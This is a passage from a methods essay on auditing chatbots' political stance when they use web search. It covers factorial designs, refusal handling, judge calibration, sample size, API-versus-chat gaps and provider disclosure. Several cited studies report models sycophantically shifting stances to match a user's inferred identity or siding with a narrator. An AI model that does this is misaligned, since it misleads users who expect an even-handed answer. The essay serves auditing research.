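| Model's own queries | +0.30 | +0.12 | 0.18 |
| Neutral queries | +0.18 | +0.04 | 0.14 |
| Effect of the queries | 0.12 | 0.08 | |

The model's own queries raise the score by 0.12 with native search and by 0.08 with the fixed index. Native search raises it by 0.18 with the model's own queries and by 0.14 with neutral ones. The averages are

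query effect = (0.12 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.10

search-layer effect = (0.18 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.16

Together they make 0.26, which is the whole gap between the highest score and the lowest (0.30 − 0.04). This always works. If the four scores are *a* and *c* in the top row and *b* and *d* in the bottom row, then

[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)] / 2 + [(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] / 2 = *a* − *d*

The query effect is larger with native search than with the fixed index, and the difference between the two is the interaction:

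interaction = 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04

The provider's engine amplifies whatever slant the model's queries have. It may, for example, rank pages that share a query's point of view higher than the fixed engine does. The lowest score is +0.04. Separately, the model's own queries add 0.08 and native search adds 0.14, which brings the sum to +0.26. A further 0.04 appears only when the two are combined, and the averages assign 0.02 of it to each.

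A developer deciding what to repair should look at the individual cells as well as the averages. Replacing the model's queries with neutral ones would lower the product's score by 0.12, because the product uses native search. Replacing only the engine would lower it by 0.18.

Three cells would take less work than four, and a chain of three conditions still splits the total exactly. Xiao and Yu used such a chain to compare models that had no search record, an irrelevant record or a dead-end record. But the split can depend on the order of the steps, and an auditor with only three cells wouldn't know if it did. In the nuclear example, the search layer would account for 0.14 of the gap if the queries were changed before the engine, and 0.18 if the engine were changed first.

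The hardest cell to fill is neutral queries with native search, because the model normally writes the query inside the provider's service. The auditor can tell the model to search for an exact phrase, then discard any run where the logged query differs. That instruction could affect the answer, so in the cell where the model writes its own queries, it should get a similar instruction to search in its own words.

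The +0.04 in the last cell combines the effects of the model's training, the wording of the questions and any lean in the fixed index, so it is not the model's "true" stance. The closed-book arm helps to separate these effects, and a second fixed index would help more.

### Questions worded from both sides

Loaded wording shifts a model's stance even without search, so each question should come in two versions, one in each side's vocabulary. The auditor can then report the average stance and the gap between the two wordings for every arm. If the pro-nuclear wording scores +0.45 and the anti-nuclear wording scores -0.15, the average is +0.15 and the gap is 0.60. In the Iran audit, changing the engine altered the gap much more than the average. An auditor can put either number into the two-by-two table.

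The choice of questions also affects how large a model's lean looks. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel compared six models' answers with those of Americans on 1,540 survey questions. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of the questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure was 75% to 82%. Neither range is more correct, but an auditor who used only the most divisive questions without saying so would make the models look more partisan. The auditor should settle the list of questions and the rule for choosing them before seeing any answers.

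### Counting refusals

Scoring a refusal as 0 treats it as a balanced answer, which can make a change in refusal rate look like a change in stance. Suppose that without search, a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and its 20 answers have an average stance score of +0.8. With search, it refuses only 20, and its 80 answers also average +0.8. If each refusal counts as 0, the overall average rises from +0.16 to +0.64, even though the answers lean equally far in both cases and only the refusal rate has changed.

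Yang and colleagues leave refusals out of the score and count them separately. They do the same with answers that a content filter blocked or that the judge failed to classify. When they compare two conditions, they use only the questions that got a usable answer in both. They also check whether the refusals could have changed their result, by scoring every refusal as opposed, then neutral, then in favour. Their defence still reduced the lean in all eight settings.

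Timoneda applies a stricter test to the finding that systems agree with their users on abortion. It assigns each refused answer to whichever end of the scale would most weaken the finding. GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time, and its answers became 0.79 points more liberal, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each step in the user's identity. The test gave a range of 0.32 to 1.08, which is entirely above zero, so the finding holds for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's answers moved by 1.53 points per step, but it refused 76% of the time. Its range ran from -2.04 to 2.76, which includes zero, so the test can't confirm the finding for DeepSeek.

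The same idea gives limits for an average stance score. If a model refuses a fraction *r* of the questions and its other answers average *m*, the score with every refusal filled in would lie between

(1 − *r*)*m* − *r* and (1 − *r*)*m* + *r*

For the closed-book model above, the limits are -0.64 and +0.96. With search they are +0.44 and +0.84.

Researchers disagree about whether an answer that endorses neither side is a refusal, so an audit of search should probably record both whether each answer takes a position and which way its text leans overall. One-sided search results may change which side gets the longer and better argument without changing how willing the model is to give an opinion. The audit also has to keep refusals off the stance scale. Gazzetta's scale scored a refusal one point below agreement with the Iranian government, so any refusal averaged into the score would have counted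 as more pro-government than outright agreement.

### Checking the judge

A large audit produces thousands of answers, so a model usually judges them. Model judges often disagree. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models to score free-text answers, and any two agreed on whether an answer was against, neutral or for only 61% to 72% of the time. Their scores were within one point on a five-point scale in 81% to 87% of cases, so most disagreements were small.

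The auditor should remove the model's name, the arm and the list of sources from each answer before the judge sees it, and should choose a judge from a company whose models are not in the test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat pairs of countries in conflict, follows the second rule. It also rescores every pair of answers with a second judge and has two people assess 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. If a model answers one country's version of a question but refuses the other's, the study counts the pair as unequal treatment.

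An audit can also check its judges, with little extra work, by having them score control answers whose lean is known. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges one clearly left-leaning answer, one clearly right-leaning answer and one meant to be balanced. On a scale where positive scores mean left, the answers averaged 50.1, -62.3 and 15.5 respectively. Either the judges' zero point was off-centre or the third answer was less balanced than intended, and one answer of each kind isn't enough to tell which.

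A constant error of this sort does little harm in an audit with several arms, because it cancels when the auditor subtracts one arm from another. An error that differs between arms does not cancel. Answers written after a search tend to contain more figures and quotations, and a judge may mistake a report of one side's claims for agreement with them. If the true share of favourable answers is *θ*, and the judge recognizes a fraction *q*₁ of the favourable answers and a fraction *q*₀ of the others, the share that it reports is

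*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

Suppose half the answers in each arm are favourable, and the judge correctly labels 90% of them in both arms. It mislabels 20% of the other answers as favourable in the closed-book arm and 40% in the search arm. The measured share of favourable answers is then 55% without search and 65% with it, a ten-point difference even though search didn't change the true share.

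The remedy is to have people label a random sample from each arm, estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ separately, and solve for the true share:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Both arms in the example then come out at 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the margin of error should account for the labelled sample as well as the test itself, because the estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁ are also uncertain. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals calculated from uncorrected scores never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for several models without evidence that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, and the same warning applies to using one correction for several arms.

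Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. On a scale from 0 to 10, Timoneda's human coder was within one point of the model judges on 78% of answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three model judges correlated at 0.626 with the average from three people on 100 answers, taken from the condition in which the judges agreed least. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), two research assistants and a model graded ChatGPT conversations for behaviours such as flattery, and each assistant agreed more with the model than with the other assistant. An auditor should therefore use at least two people and publish how often they agree, so that readers can tell how reliable the human labels are.

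### How many topics and how many runs

Gazzetta found that up to 21% of prompts got a different score on a second run, so a single run per question is too few. But extra runs soon stop helping. With *T* topics, *Q* questions on each and *R* runs of each question, the variance of an average score is roughly

*A*/*T* + *B*/(*TQ*) + *C*/(*TQR*)

where *A* is the variance between topics, *B* between questions on one topic and *C* between runs of one question. The following table assumes standard deviations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. The standard error is the square root of the variance above, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.

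| Topics | Questions per topic | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 3 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 5 | 6 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 5 | 3 | 0.036 |

Doubling the number of topics cuts the error by nearly a third, while doubling the number of runs reduces it by almost nothing. Five questions about nuclear power are not five independent tests of a model's politics, because a search engine that returns critical pages for one will probably do so for the rest.

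Yang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole topics. They draw 42 topics at random from their 42, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. They do this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With 210 questions, their intervals extended about 0.10 on either side of the score. With an audit of that size, it would be hard to confirm the query effect of 0.10 in the worked example and impossible to confirm the interaction of 0.04. If the four cells are equally noisy and their errors independent, the interaction's standard error is twice that of either average effect. Measuring an interaction of 0.04 as reliably as an average effect of 0.10 would then take about 25 times as much data. Most auditors should report the interaction with its interval but draw no conclusions from it.

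### The version and the way in

Researchers usually access models through an API, the interface companies provide for developers' software, because it is cheap and easy to automate, but the public mostly uses a chat interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts through both interfaces, within seconds of each other, to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Across nine standard tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat interface. For GPT-5.4 the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API.

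The route also changed how the systems ranked. The correlation between the two rankings for each test averaged 0.52 across tests. It was 0.96 on a test where the systems' scores were far apart and 0.11 on one where they were close together, as stance scores often are.

One of the nine tests comes fairly close to measuring stance. It presents a personal dispute twice, with the moral positions reversed, and records how often the model sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in the chat interface than through the API, so an audit of the API would have understated how readily the product agrees with its users.

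Search can't explain these gaps between the chat interfaces and the APIs, because Wang and colleagues switched it off in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it. They tried to close the gaps by adding publicly circulated versions of the chat products' system prompts to the API requests. This made the API answers about as variable as the chat answers, but the average gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings, which control how random the output is, had no detectable effect on accuracy. They could not confirm that the chat interface and the API used the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from differences between versions.

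The gap between API and chat results can go either way, so no simple correction would help. Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with two ChatGPT models through the chat interface and through API versions that OpenAI offered for evaluating the chat product. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models answered psychological questionnaires by both routes and scored as less hostile through the API.

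A model reached by the same route can also behave differently later. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API version with August results from SpiralBench, an automated test by their co-author Sam Paech, on the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. They had requested the model as "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point to a new version at any time. Where a provider offers dated versions that it promises not to change, an auditor should use one.

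Chat products rarely allow that. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. The chatbots rated 40 actions by American presidents from -5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). The ratings were mostly stable. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. For every chatbot except Mistral's, ratings made 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62, which is less than the gap of at least 0.67 between different companies' chatbots on a single day.

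Three changes in the services shifted the ratings, with little or no sign to users. Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. The average distance of its ratings from zero fell from 2.80 points to 2.04 at one setting and from 2.89 to 1.97 at the other. This ended the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on the days when it reported a different training cutoff date. Mistral's chatbot became permanently milder and less confident after the company moved the account to a new interface.

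An auditor who had run Opus's closed-book arm on 16 September and its search arm a week later would have wrongly concluded that search made the model more opinionated. On a scale from -1 to +1, its positions would have appeared 0.15 to 0.18 further from zero with search, a false effect as large as the search-layer effect in the worked example. Interleaving the runs of the two arms prevents this error. Repeating a small set of questions every day would reveal such a change even if the provider didn't announce it.

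Vasilyev's chatbots rated all the items in one prompt, in an order that changed daily. Ratings from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than ratings from the same day, and Vasilyev thinks the change in order is the most likely reason. Asking each question in a fresh chat removes that source of noise.

As a practical compromise, auditors can run the experimental arms through an API, where they control the search, and put a sample of the same questions through the chat product at the same time. If the native-search results from the API and the product agree, the explanation from the API arms probably applies to the product; otherwise, the findings explain only the API's behavior.

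### Cost

A six-arm audit with 40 topics, five questions on each, two wordings and three runs needs 1,200 answers per arm, or 7,200 per model. Gazzetta collected 1,152 answers in about three hours of machine time, compared with roughly 75 hours of researchers' work for its earlier manual audit, and spent a sum in the low hundreds of dollars. At that rate, 7,200 answers would cost perhaps one or two thousand dollars. Searches are a small part of this cost if the auditor supplies them. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) reports paying $1,499 for about 1.24 million Google searches, or roughly a tenth of a cent each.

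Auditing through the chat interface requires more time than money. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours, so collecting 1,200 answers would take a full day. They also note that companies' terms of service may forbid automated use. Human labelling is probably the largest expense, and it is the one auditors most often skip. An auditor short of money should drop arms that aren't relevant to the target before dropping topics or human checks. For instance, a regulator testing a product can leave out the shuffled order.

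### A web that changes

Researchers can't repeat an earlier search under the same conditions, because the web changes. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated 938 recorded requests to online tools and data services, and only 33% had the same effect as before. For scholarly and government sources ranked by search, the figure was 19% to 25%. Almost none of the requests failed outright, so a researcher who looked only for error messages would have missed the changes. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks AI agents' claims against the live pages they cite, and the same outputs scored 68.98% at first and 61.42% thirty days later.

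Because the web changes, an auditor should keep a record of what the model received. *VistaHop* (2026), a test of visual search, logs the search provider, the query, each result's rank, URL, title and extract, and the time of retrieval. For a stance audit, the log should also include the pages the model opened and the text it received from them. Some of this information must be captured immediately. Google's citations use redirect URLs that expire within days, so Gazzetta's software followed each one to the real site during collection.

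Stored results also let auditors replay some searches. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific safety risks, saves the full response to every search and reuses it when a later run repeats the query. This works well for fixed queries but less well when models write their own, because a new query has no saved response and goes to the live web. A fixed collection of documents, such as the one in *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), can answer new queries too, but it is much smaller and tidier than the web.

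Restricting a live engine to pages published before a cutoff date is a weaker substitute. *OWE-Bench* tested this with 150 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. A model that searched with only a publication-date filter predicted the outcomes better than a betting market had at the time, presumably because later information had leaked through. A stricter snapshot, which also restricted the content, removed that advantage. Even the snapshot slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent after the cutoff, so it had not restored the engine's old ranking.

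None of this makes a native-search result repeatable. The result is a measurement of one product at one time, so the auditor should date it, as pollsters date an opinion poll. Comparisons between arms are more reliable because the web was the same for all of them.

### Queries the auditor can't see

Some products don't show the model's queries or the pages it received. In the fixed-index arm, the auditor's own software runs the search, so the auditor can record every query and the pages returned. The queries show what the model tends to search for, though the model may write different ones for a tool it wasn't trained with.

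In the native arm, the auditor can treat the hidden steps as a single unit. The difference from the closed-book arm still measures how search changes the answer, even if nobody outside the company can explain what causes the change. The auditor can't use the four-cell design in this case, because they can't confirm which query ran, so an honest report would give only the total effect.

### No agreed neutral point

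Equal shares, votes, polls and press coverage all give different definitions of a balanced answer, and no audit can choose between them on technical grounds. Most of the design doesn't need to. If an auditor thinks that the right score for a question is *b*, and the model scores *s*₁ with search and *s*₂ without it, the effect of search is

(*s*₁ − *b*) − (*s*₂ − *b*) = *s*₁ − *s*₂

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the baseline, so two people who disagree about what the answer should be can still agree that search moved it by 0.20, though they will disagree about whether that was an improvement. For example, a shift from -0.10 to +0.10 leaves the answer equally far from zero, and the new answer may be better or worse supported than the old one.

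Choosing a baseline is still a problem, because someone has to write the "neutral" queries. An auditor can rely less on that person's judgement by running three sets of queries: favourable, critical and balanced. If answers based on the model's own queries score about the same as those based on the favourable set, that result is informative even if people disagree about whether the balanced set is balanced.

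### What providers would have to disclose

Outsiders can already run most of these arms, but they lack a reliable account of what happened in the native arm. Five items attached to each answer would provide it.

| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | detecting silent updates between arms |
| Whether a search ran, and on which engine | separating the model from the search layer |
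| The queries, word for word | measuring the query effect |
| The addresses returned, in order, with the time | measuring the effect of ranking |
| The pages opened and how much of each the model received | telling unread evidence from rejected evidence |

The first three are the minimum. Gazzetta asks for only one, the name of the engine behind each response, which it says would have made its own correction unnecessary. Providers may have legal reasons not to hand over publishers' text, but they could instead share a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. An auditor could then compare codes to confirm that two arms received the same page.

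A company has a fair reason to limit ranked lists to approved researchers, since the lists could help people who want to manipulate its results. But the engine's name and the model's version are of little use to a manipulator, so this risk is a poor reason to withhold them.

Audits of a product also need an API version that behaves like the product. Kirgis and colleagues cite ChatGPT's router, which sends some sensitive conversations to a different model and which researchers could not test at scale. Until companies provide such an API, auditors will have to keep asking some of their questions in the chat interface, one conversation at a time.
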